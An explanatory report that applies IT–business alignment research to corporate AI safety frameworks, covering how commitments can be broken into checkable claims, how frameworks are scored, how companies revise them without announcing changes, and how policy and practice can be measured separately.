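# What IT–Business Alignment Research Predicts for Corporate AI Safety Commitments

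## What the two fields study and why they can be compared

IT–business alignment is the degree to which a company's information technology and its business strategy support each other. Researchers in information systems, the academic discipline concerned with how organizations use computers, have studied it since the late 1970s. They ask whether technical staff build and run what the company's strategy calls for, how to tell, and what the company gains if they do.

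AI safety commitments are much younger. They are public statements by AI companies about what they will or will not do to limit the risks of their models. For example, a company may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to hold it back until safeguards are ready. Someone reading such a promise, like a chief executive reading an IT plan, worries about whether a statement from the top of a company reaches the people who do the technical work.

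### The problem behind IT–business alignment

Companies first bought computers to automate payroll and accounting, which didn't require a strategy. In the 1980s, a few firms found that computer systems could also win customers. American Hospital Supply, later part of Baxter Healthcare, gave hospitals an electronic system for ordering supplies, and Federal Express used its own systems to set a new standard for overnight delivery. Many other companies spent heavily on computers with little benefit, and measured productivity across the economy barely rose.

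Henderson and Venkatraman (1990), of the MIT Sloan School of Management, argued in *Strategic Alignment* that managers had treated IT as a service department whose job was efficiency. They thought that adding powerful systems to an unchanged organization was unlikely to bring a competitive advantage. They published the best-known version of their alignment model in 1993, and later researchers still start from it. *IT-Business Strategic Alignment* (Gerow, 2011), a dissertation that reviews 184 papers, reports that executives had by then ranked alignment among their top concerns for thirty years, though studies conflict on whether it improves a company's results.

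### Henderson and Venkatraman's model

The model divides a company's choices into four domains. Business strategy covers what the company sells and to whom, what it does better than its rivals, and which partnerships it enters. Business processes ("organizational infrastructure and processes" in full) are the reporting lines, workflows and skills that carry out the strategy. IT is divided the same way. IT strategy covers which technologies to rely on, what those systems must do especially well, and whether to build them, buy them or share them with a partner. IT processes are the architecture, the daily work of developing, maintaining and monitoring systems, and the skills of the staff who do it.

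The unusual step was separating IT strategy from IT processes. A company can choose the right IT strategy and still run its IT processes badly. American Express decided to invest in electronic imaging so that cardholders would get copies of their receipts with the monthly statement. That decision was part of IT strategy, while running the company's data centers was part of IT processes.

Henderson and Venkatraman's main claim was that a match between any two domains is not enough. In their field research, they found a company whose planners had considered all four domains but whose managers still thought the planning was ineffective. The planners had reviewed the link between business strategy and business processes twice but had never asked whether the technical staff could turn the IT strategy into working systems. Trouble moving from one generation of systems to the next became a major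 cause of the project's failure.

That is one anecdote, and the 1990 paper contains no test of the model. It ends with propositions about which kinds of planning should work best, and Henderson and Venkatraman wrote that only systematic field research could confirm or refute them. The model is more useful as a map of where mismatches can occur.

Later researchers used "alignment" for several of those places at once, and Gerow counts this among the reasons their results conflict. Four kinds of alignment need separate names, and a supermarket chain that hopes to win customers through home delivery can illustrate them all.

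Intellectual alignment is the match between business strategy and IT strategy. The chain has it if this year's IT plan funds an ordering website and route-planning software rather than new checkout tills. Operational alignment is the match between business processes and IT processes. If warehouse staff start picking orders at five in the morning, the stock system has to refresh before then. Cross-domain alignment is the match between the strategy of one side and the processes of the other. The chain lacks it if it advertises same-day delivery but its IT department runs a scheduling system that needs a day's notice.

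Social alignment is the state in which business and technical managers understand each other's goals and plans and are committed to them. The definition comes from Reich and Benbasat's *Measuring the Information Systems–Business Strategy Relationship*, a study of ten business units in the Canadian life insurance industry. With social alignment, the supermarket's head of deliveries could explain why the software team wants to replace the scheduling system and would argue for its budget. Gerow's review treats social alignment as a precursor of the other three types because managers who understand each other are more likely to produce plans and systems that match.

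### What an AI safety commitment is

The White House collected the first broad set of commitments in 2023, from seven companies in July and eight more in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises, including to have systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on what the systems could and could not do. The list included no level of danger at which a company would have to stop, and no penalty.

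Also in September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a more specific document, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first frontier safety framework, a company document that names dangerous capabilities, the tests for them, and the safeguards or halts that follow. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, and four more joined later. The text of the agreement is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under this text, each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also agreed to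 assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work. They could change their approach if they explained the changes publicly.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. At about the same time, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had agreed to the Seoul text but had not published one. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

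Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company must add safeguards. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set one for models that can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only basic relevant training, create a known biological or chemical threat. Staff test whether a model has reached this threshold, and if it has, OpenAI commits not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A higher threshold covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. For these, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

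METR read the twelve documents for nine elements:

| Element | What it covers | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that trigger new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and misuse after release | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Conditions for not releasing a model | 9 |
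| Halting development | Conditions for stopping work on a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When, and how often, staff must test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | How the company revises the document | 12 |

All twelve companies describe safeguards, some form of oversight and a way of changing the document, but fewer say when they would stop. The fewest commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, even though a threshold means little if the test understates those abilities. The counts show whether a framework has a passage on a subject but don't measure how firm the passage is, and METR describes several of the elements as "intentions". The documents also differ in scope. Cohere's, for instance, concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs,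 while most of the others focus on catastrophes.

California then enacted the first state law of this kind at the end of September 2025. Industry lobbying had weakened the bill, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). Large developers in the law's scope must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that cover safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois governor signed the latest of the three laws on July 6, 2026, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

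### How the comparison works

A company's published safety commitment corresponds to business strategy in the older research on IT–business alignment, and its development and release of models correspond to IT processes. The relevant match is therefore cross-domain, between a public statement and daily technical work.

Henderson and Venkatraman described two routes by which a business strategy reaches IT processes, and both have a plausible counterpart in an AI company. The first, called strategy execution in the 1993 version of the model, goes through business processes, such as required committee approval for each release. The second, called technology transformation, goes through the technical plan, which sets what tests engineers will build and how much computing time they will reserve to run them. The failed project in their field research suggests that a company could publish a threshold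 and appoint a committee to enforce it without ever asking whether its testers can finish their work between the end of training and the launch.

Social alignment also has a counterpart in whether the executives who signed the commitment and the researchers who train the models understand it the same way. In both fields, the target changes over time. Henderson and Venkatraman compared alignment to shooting at a moving target, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine numbered versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

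The comparison is uncertain because a company expects to profit from its business strategy, while a safety commitment may require it to give up or delay a profitable product. The comparison needs to be tested before anyone uses it to make forecasts, and that test comes after the evidence from both fields.

### Decoupling

Researchers on IT–business alignment usually treat a gap between strategy and practice as a fault that managers would repair if they could see it. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) had already offered a different explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organizations adopt many of their offices, policies and programs because society regards these as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the work improves. But the general rules often fit the particular work badly, and strict inspection would only document the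 misfit. So organizations keep the rules, inspect little and leave staff to sort things out informally.

Decoupling means keeping a formal policy for outsiders to see without following it in daily work. Meyer and Rowan give the examples of hospitals, which record treatments and try to ignore data on cures, and schools, which pay more attention to producing students than to how much the students learn.

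They expected decoupling mostly where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Safety work on AI models looks like such a case, since nobody can count the accidents it has prevented. They also expected organizations in one industry to have similar formal policies but considerably different practices, so the common elements that METR found offer limited reassurance. They did not regard decoupling as fraud, since staff may sincerely support a policy and still work around it to keep things running.

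Meyer and Rowan's paper is a theory with illustrations, so it cannot establish that any AI company behaves this way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of safety grades from an advocacy group, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts a burst of documents under outside pressure, but a company that meant to change its engineering would probably also begin by writing the change down.

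### The order of the steps

Someone judging a single commitment can do the first four steps below largely from public material, but the next three require evidence from inside the company, which is harder to get.

1. Break the commitment into separate claims, each of which somebody could find to be true or false.
2. Record the policy and the practice separately, from different evidence, and only then compare them.
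3. Ask what any score for the "maturity" of the company's safety practices has been able to predict, before relying on it.
4. Set each claim beside the company's public conduct and its legal duties.
5. Look for changes in engineering work that would not have happened without the commitment.
6. Find out who in the company understands the commitment, and which of those people can stop a release.
7. See what happens to the commitment when it collides with a launch date or a competitor's new model.
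8. Decide how far the findings about IT apply to this company, and only then make a forecast.

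## Breaking a safety commitment into claims that can be checked

Someone judging a commitment needs to find the claims in it that are specific enough to be shown true or false. These claims are narrower than the subjects METR counted. One framework may contain dozens of them, mixed with hopes, background and definitions that nobody could check.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change between versions, uses a rule that works well for finding commitments. A sentence counts if its grammatical subject is the company or a named role inside it, and the verb binds that subject at any strength from "must" down to "may". Present-tense statements such as "we test every model" also count, since in a policy they read as standing promises. Descriptions of risks, definitions, advice to other companies and reports of past tests do not count. Zhu traced 41 commitments from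 OpenAI's first framework and 69 from the version of Anthropic's policy that applied until February 2026.

### The six parts of a claim

Six questions apply to each claim, though some may have no answer in its text. The questions are adapted from the dimensions Zhu uses to compare versions. For most of them, Zhu gives a case in which a company weakened a claim by changing only the part that question covers.

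1. Who acts? In August 2025 xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.
2. What triggers the duty? Microsoft used to promise a discussion of its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve.
3. What is the threshold? Google DeepMind once defined a dangerous level of AI research ability as progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. It dropped the number and now compares with "historical rates".
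4. How binding is the verb? Google DeepMind's promise that its safety case "will be updated" became "may be updated if deemed necessary".
5. What does the company disclose, to whom and when?
6. What does a bad result oblige the company to do? For models at its "high" risk threshold, Meta changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Zhu ranks verbs by strength of commitment. The strongest are "must", "will" and "commit to", along with plain statements of practice. Next come "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". However, "will" is only as strong as the words after it. A company that "will work toward" outside review has promised effort, and nobody can name a date on which it has failed.

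Zhu treats a list that follows "including" as part of the commitment, so removing an item changes the commitment, but a list that follows "for example" only illustrates the commitment.

### A sentence from Anthropic's policy

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. The public version may omit material. Anthropic promises that it "will complete a full external review process" with at least one reviewer whenever a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". That promise can be split into the following claims.

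| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, must approve the reviewer |
| Trigger | A Risk Report that is both about "highly capable" models and "significantly redacted" |
| Threshold | The policy's threshold for automated AI research, and redactions so heavy that a public reader could not assess the conclusions |
| Verb | "Will", on the top rung |
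| Disclosure | The reviewer gets a nearly complete report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days |
| Consequence | None |

The threshold needs the most explanation. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress doubles, to two years of progress in one, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. If better hardware and methods together normally multiply effective computing power by nine in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by about 81.

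This threshold is very high, and Anthropic could publish heavily redacted reports on models just below it without ever having to get an outside review, unless the Trust asked for one. The sentence also doesn't cover the separate analyses of individual models that the policy provides for between Risk Reports.

The last row matters most, and it is empty because Anthropic has not promised to do anything in response to the review. The reviewer must say where it disagrees and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model.

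What is left is a short set of claims that somebody could check for any given Risk Report:

- Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report crosses the threshold.
- The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust has judged the public version significantly redacted.
- A reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic received the report on time.
- The reviewer's findings are public.

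An outsider can easily check the last claim. The second depends on an internal judgment that Anthropic has not promised to publish, although at least 200 employees will see the unredacted report and could object.

### How much the frameworks specify

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, does something similar for the whole industry. It scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analyzing and treating risks, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed everything.

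Governance covers who decides, who may challenge the decision, who audits it and what the company reports.

| Company | Governance score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
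| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 18% |
| Best published practice | 75% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues built the bottom row by combining the highest score that any company earned on each criterion, so it shows what a framework would score if it adopted the best existing provision for each one. The median company is 55 points short of that in governance, compared with 22 to 33 points in the other three areas. This gap is hard to excuse by saying that the science is young, because another company has already written each missing provision into its framework.

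Ten of the twelve frameworks score at least 50% on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, but provisions for people who might disagree with the decision are much rarer. Seven companies score zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer is also zero. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scores 90% for a risk committee of senior managers, while nine others score zero.

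These numbers are grades for documents. Stelling and colleagues did not examine conduct, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. They also graded whether a process is present, so a company could earn a good mark for a threshold set too high to catch anything. Scorecards that include conduct can rank companies quite differently. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's second place in governance.

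The grades are also becoming outdated. According to Zhu's list of versions, six of the twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have since replaced the texts that Stelling and colleagues scored.

### What a framework permits

A high score for having a committee doesn't show whether the committee can stop anything. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined that question for the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They borrowed a method from research on how objects shape what people do with them. For instance, a speed bump discourages fast driving without making it impossible, while a locked gate refuses entry. For each passage, they asked whether the text demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action for OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or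 a delegate), its Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, and the board's safety committee.

The analysis found that OpenAI's framework requests testing for three kinds of danger (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and self-improving AI) but doesn't demand any testing. It found that the framework encourages the release of models with "medium" abilities to cause severe harm and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones, since leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without it. The framework also has a clause for relaxing safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them.

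Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its advisory committee, while Coggins and colleagues show that this committee cannot block a release. Both are right about the same text, because the power to stop a release belongs to a board committee that reviews leadership's decisions and can reverse them. Coggins and colleagues doubt the board committee's independence because the chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to lead it. They cite the 2024 announcement of its formation, but OpenAI announced that September that Altman had left it.

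I put much less weight on the claim that the framework demands nothing. Coggins and colleagues reason partly that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that test no voluntary policy could demand anything, so the label can't distinguish a firm framework from a loose one. The result about "medium" abilities is also debatable. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in its work, which looks closer to allowing the release of models with "medium" abilities than to encouraging it.

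Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one company's document and three actors and did not systematically consider how the framework interacts with regulation. California's law now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

### Measuring silent revision

Anyone who has split a framework into claims must redo part of the work when the company revises it. In principle, the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, should show which claims changed. Zhu measured how often these accounts do so.

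Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks, 43 in all, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. A change counted as material if it altered who acts, the trigger or threshold, the scope, the strength of the verb, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked what somebody who read only the company's account would learn about each material change, and sorted the changes into three groups:

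- Announced: the account identifies the change and its direction. Meta's changelog, for example, states the switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- Partially announced: the account names the kind of commitment but leaves out the direction or the substance. When Google DeepMind removed "e.g. 2x" from its threshold, its announcement reported that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
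- Silent: the account does not point to the change at all. OpenAI's first framework promised continued access for outside researchers and governments. In the second version only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remains, and none of the changelog's twelve items mentions this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. It comes in two forms, because people may disagree about whether a partial announcement is good enough. With M for all material changes, P for partially announced ones and S for silent ones:

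Strict rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

When OpenAI replaced its first framework with the second, it made 42 material changes. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not announce the other 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes includes the partially announced ones and is (10 + 14) / 42, or 57%. The lenient rate excludes them and is 10 / 42, or 24%.

Across the eight pairs for which the company published an account of the changes, Zhu found 392 material changes. The accounts did not identify 64% of them on a strict reading, or 30% on a lenient one. A long account did not help much. Anthropic explained its February 2026 revision in more than 14,000 words, but still did not identify 67% of the changes on the strict reading.

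A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, discloses every change. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions. These count as zero silence by definition, so Zhu left them out of the pooled rates. Zhu also left out xAI's four revisions, which came with no account of the changes. The 64% therefore covers only revisions that companies explained in prose or lists.

The result on the direction of change uses a different base, the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs. Of these, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. When the 173 new commitments are included, these three kinds of change make up 48% of all material changes. Quoting only the 75% would leave out the new commitments that companies added while loosening old ones.

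The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. A one-line account of a section will miss more changes if the coder splits that section into ten commitments than if the coder counts it as one. When Zhu counted sections, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### How far to trust the coding

Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding from a written codebook, and Zhu was the only human to review the results. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 rows that led to one change. The models then repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined all 249 rows where a repeat disagreed with the earlier codes.

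Repeats by similar models can show that the procedure gives stable answers, but not that the answers are correct, because the models may misread a passage in the same way. Only a second person, coding without seeing Zhu's results, could test that, and no one has done it. Zhu also wrote the codebook and held the hypothesis. Anthropic's two revisions supplied 165 of the 392 changes, so Claude was also partly coding its own developer's policy.

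The checks show that the figures on whether companies announced their changes are fragile. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments and agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced it, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is below the 0.667 usually needed for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partially announced.

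The re-examination also lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. I think "about three in five" is a reasonable reading of the strict rate, while the lenient rate is quite uncertain. The direction of change looks like the most reliable of the three results.

### Oversight or decoupling

Zhu considers two explanations for the silence. One comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* launch decision. In a large organization people specialize, and nobody sees the sum of the small deviations. On this account, the people who write a framework's changelog describe the changes they meant to make, theme by theme, and miss individual commitments that also changed. This failure of oversight can happen without anyone trying to hide anything. It fits the partially announced changes, which make up a third of the total.

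If companies left out changes by accident, there would be no reason to expect them to omit weakenings more often than strengthenings. Decoupling does give a reason, because an organization that keeps a policy partly for outsiders to see will describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, and the same pattern appeared in seven of the eight pairs. In Google DeepMind's most recent revision, the company's account identified none of the six weakenings and eight of the ten strengthenings.

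This difference suggests decoupling, but I think the evidence is weaker than it first appears. On the lenient reading, the difference shrinks to 33% against 30%. Companies usually mention the area in which they weakened something but leave out that it got weaker. Zhu's test for the difference also treats every change as independent, although changes cluster within revisions, and some revisions contain only two or four strengthenings. Another possible explanation is that the people who write changelogs are simply proud of what is new.

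Zhu compared one text with another and did not look at daily work. A company could quietly weaken a promise because its engineers had never kept it, or to make the document match what they were already doing.

### Versions and records to keep

Someone judging a commitment should save the evidence at the start, because companies replace it. The following records are worth keeping:

- The version in force on the date of the conduct in question. A release in January 2026 falls under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause in the version that followed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was on the way. Two weeks later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company designated Astra as its first model at the "Critical"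 level for cyberattacks. To judge how OpenAI handled Astra, one needs the text that applied on that day.
- The file itself, with the date of download and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file). Zhu found nine cases in which a company swapped a file without giving it a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta's replacement changed both the scope of its framework and the condition for withholding a model.
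- The previous version, and every account of the revision, including changelogs, redlines and announcements. Anthropic lists its earlier versions and their redlines on its policy page. For xAI, one has to compare the texts directly.
- Companion documents. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits out of its main policy and into a separate compliance framework without saying so in its account of the revision. Three earlier versions of that compliance framework are no longer on the site that hosted them.
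- Public goals and their deadlines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or changed. One is a goal from February 2026 to match its bug-bounty participants at finding ways around its safeguards, with a target date of January 1, 2027. Anthropic recorded it as complete on October 6.
- A claim sheet with one row per claim, containing the exact wording, the version, the six parts and a note wherever the wording allows two readings. It is best to fill this in before looking at what the company did, since it is easy to read a vague threshold generously once one knows which side of it a model fell on.

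## Measuring policy and practice separately

Once the claims are listed, the quickest way to find out whether a company keeps them is to ask someone who works there. Many researchers on IT–business alignment have measured the match between strategy and practice this way. Others have recorded strategy and practice separately and calculated the match themselves. The two methods give very different results, which affects how much to trust a company's account of its own safety work.

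### Asking about the match or calculating it

In a perception questionnaire, insiders directly judge how well strategy and practice match. At the supermarket chain that hopes to win customers through home delivery, the head of IT might rate the statement "our IT plan supports our business plan" from one to seven.

With a fit measure, researchers record strategy and practice separately and then compute how closely they match. A researcher might ask the chief executive how much the chain relies on home delivery, look up how much of the IT budget goes to the ordering website, and compare the two without asking anyone at the chain to judge the match.

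A fit measure can use questionnaire data. Gerow counted a study as a fit study if managers described each side without rating the match between them. As a check, three people each re-coded ten of Gerow's papers and agreed with at least 95% of the entries, but one of them put four fit studies in the wrong group because those studies used questionnaires.

Of the papers Gerow reviewed, 63 used perception questionnaires and 46 used fit measures. Questionnaires are cheaper, and Gerow's own next study relied on a 38-item survey of 140 chief information officers. Luftman's maturity score, the best known in the field, also depends on what managers think of their own company.

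### Six kinds of fit

Researchers who calculate a match have to decide what counts as one. Venkatraman, who co-authored the four-domain model, complained in *The Concept of Fit in Strategy Research* (1986) that researchers often described fit in one way and calculated it in another. The paper distinguishes six kinds of fit.

| Kind of fit | What the researcher asks | The same question about safety commitments |
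|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Does the effect of one thing on results depend on another? | Does a strict policy prevent incidents only where the safety team is large? |
| Mediation | Does one thing affect results by changing another? | Does a strict policy prevent incidents because the company hires testers to carry it out? |
| Matching | How far apart are two things? | How many weeks of testing did the company promise, and how many did it allow? |
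| Gestalts | Which combinations of features keep recurring? | Do companies fall into a few types, such as a strict policy with few testers? |
| Profile deviation | How far is a company from an ideal set of practices? | How far are six observed practices from the six the company promised? |
| Covariation | Do several things rise and fall together? | Do companies that test carefully also guard their models carefully? |

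Moderation, mediation, gestalts and covariation need data on many companies. Moderation and mediation also need a measure of results, which is hard to find for safety work. Someone judging a single commitment can use matching to check one practice and profile deviation to check several.

Researchers have to choose a measure of fit before they see the data. Venkatraman describes a study by Drazin and Van de Ven in which the same data supported a theory under one kind of fit but not under another. He also reports a simulation in which moderation, mediation and matching almost never all agreed. Someone who tries several measures and keeps the most favorable could therefore make a company look better without changing the data.

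### How Gerow combined the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Gerow searched research databases for work up to March 2010, using the many names researchers give alignment, including "linkage", "harmony" and "fusion". Gerow also went through twelve journals article by article and wrote to the papers' authors to ask for unpublished results. Because journals tend to favor strong results, Gerow also accepted dissertations and conference papers.

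Of the 184 papers, 120 dropped out:

- 8 dealt only with social alignment.
- 12 studied something other than whole companies, such as business units or single projects.
- 99 offered no usable correlations. Some of these were purely theoretical, but in 75 cases the numbers were missing from the paper and Gerow could not get them from the authors.
- 1 reused data from another paper.

That left 64 papers with 82 separate datasets. More papers were excluded for missing numbers than were kept. If researchers are more likely to leave out weak correlations, Gerow's averages are somewhat too high.

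Gerow then corrected for measurement error. Survey answers are noisy, and noise makes two things look less related than they are. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by a term for the reliability of each measure, a number from 0 to 1 that shows how consistently a set of questions measures one thing:

Corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

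For example, an observed correlation of 0.30 between measures with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 becomes 0.30 / √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.35. Gerow applied the correction to the averages, using the reliabilities the studies reported.

### Questionnaires against fit measures

Intellectual alignment, the match between business strategy and IT strategy, was the only kind with enough studies for Gerow to compare the two methods. The corrected correlations differ widely:

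| Relationship | Questionnaire studies | Fit studies |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual alignment and financial performance | 0.56 (13 datasets, 1,880 companies) | 0.27 (9 datasets, 1,476 companies) |
| Intellectual alignment and social alignment | 0.68 (21 datasets, 2,878 companies) | 0.27 (4 datasets, 498 companies) |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. In questionnaire studies, intellectual alignment accounts for about 32% of the variation in financial performance, and social alignment for about 46%. In fit studies, each accounts for about 7%.

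Gerow had predicted the direction of the gap and attributes it to how questionnaires work. If the same manager judges both the match and the company's results, a general feeling that things are going well will raise both answers. The answers then correlate even if the match had no effect on the results.

The fit studies also had consistent results. Chance and measurement error could explain all of the variation among the nine that measured financial performance. Among the questionnaire studies, those two factors explained only 9% of the variation, and Gerow estimates that the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.90, depending on the companies. The result of one questionnaire study is therefore a poor predictor of the next.

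This comparison doesn't establish that 0.27 is accurate and 0.56 is inflated, because Gerow compared different studies rather than the same companies measured both ways. The questionnaire studies may also have differed in other respects, such as how many people answered for each company.

Fit measures have their own weakness, which lowers their correlations. Many of them subtract one score from another, and Venkatraman warns that the difference is less reliable than the original scores. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.5, the reliability of their difference is only 0.6. Correcting for the reliability of the original scores would make up for only part of that loss. The true correlation may well lie between the two figures.

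Gerow also compared studies in which one person answered for the company with studies in which two people answered the same questions. The correlation between intellectual alignment and financial performance was 0.45 with one respondent and 0.40 with two. The correlation between intellectual and social alignment fell more, from 0.65 to 0.49. Gerow suggests that managers answer more carefully about finances because outsiders can look up the figures, while nobody can look up how well two departments understand each other. This explanation is a guess, since the ranges around these averages overlap, but it is relevant to safety claims because some are much easier to check than others.

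### The alignment paradox

Some studies found that companies with closely matched business and IT strategies did no better than others, or even did worse. Researchers called this the alignment paradox. One proposed explanation was that a company can fit its systems so tightly to its current strategy that it struggles to change them when the strategy changes.

Gerow looked at three kinds of alignment (intellectual, operational and cross-domain) and three kinds of result (financial performance, productivity and benefit to customers). The average correlation for each of the nine pairings was positive, ranging from 0.28 to 0.55. Gerow concluded in the dissertation that no paradox exists at the level of whole companies. In a revised version published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2014, Gerow and three co-authors wrote more cautiously that there was not much of a paradox.

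All the correlations given here come from the 2011 dissertation, and the published ones are not identical. *MIS Quarterly Research Curation on Information Systems Alignment* (Benbya, Leidner and Preston, 2019) summarizes the 2014 version and reports that operational alignment has a weaker link with financial performance than cross-domain alignment. In the dissertation, operational alignment has the stronger link, at 0.32 against 0.29 for cross-domain alignment. The other rankings in the summary agree with the dissertation.

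Benbya and colleagues also read the 2014 results less optimistically, describing the link with performance as positive across studies but negative in some situations. For example, a company might put so much effort into planning that it neglects its actual work, or its executives might match its strategies without involving middle managers.

Cross-domain alignment, the kind that corresponds to a safety commitment, is among the types with the least evidence. Its correlation of 0.29 with financial performance comes from seven datasets, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.56. These data can't show how much a questionnaire would inflate the correlation.

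Gerow also warns that correlations do not show causation. Companies that are doing well may have more money to spend on matching their IT to their strategy. The same could easily happen in AI, where a rich company can afford both a detailed safety framework and a large team of testers, even if the framework did not lead it to hire them.

### Profile deviation step by step

In *How Does Strategic Alignment Affect Firm Performance?*, Sabherwal, Sabherwal and colleagues (2019) used profile deviation to measure alignment without asking anyone about it.

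They first inferred each company's business strategy from six figures, including its research spending and how efficiently it used its assets. They classified companies as Defenders, which compete on efficiency and stability; Prospectors, which take risks to be first with something new; or Analyzers, which fall in between. The 2,224 company-years included 804 Defenders, 931 Analyzers and 489 Prospectors.

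Next, they set out how each type should divide its IT budget among six areas. A Defender should spend a high share on outsourcing, hardware, applications and maintenance, and a low share on IT research and its own IT staff. They scored high as 0.5, medium as 0 and low as −0.5. The actual spending came from a survey by the magazine *InformationWeek*, in which companies reported only what they spent. The researchers then worked out how closely that spending matched the ideal.

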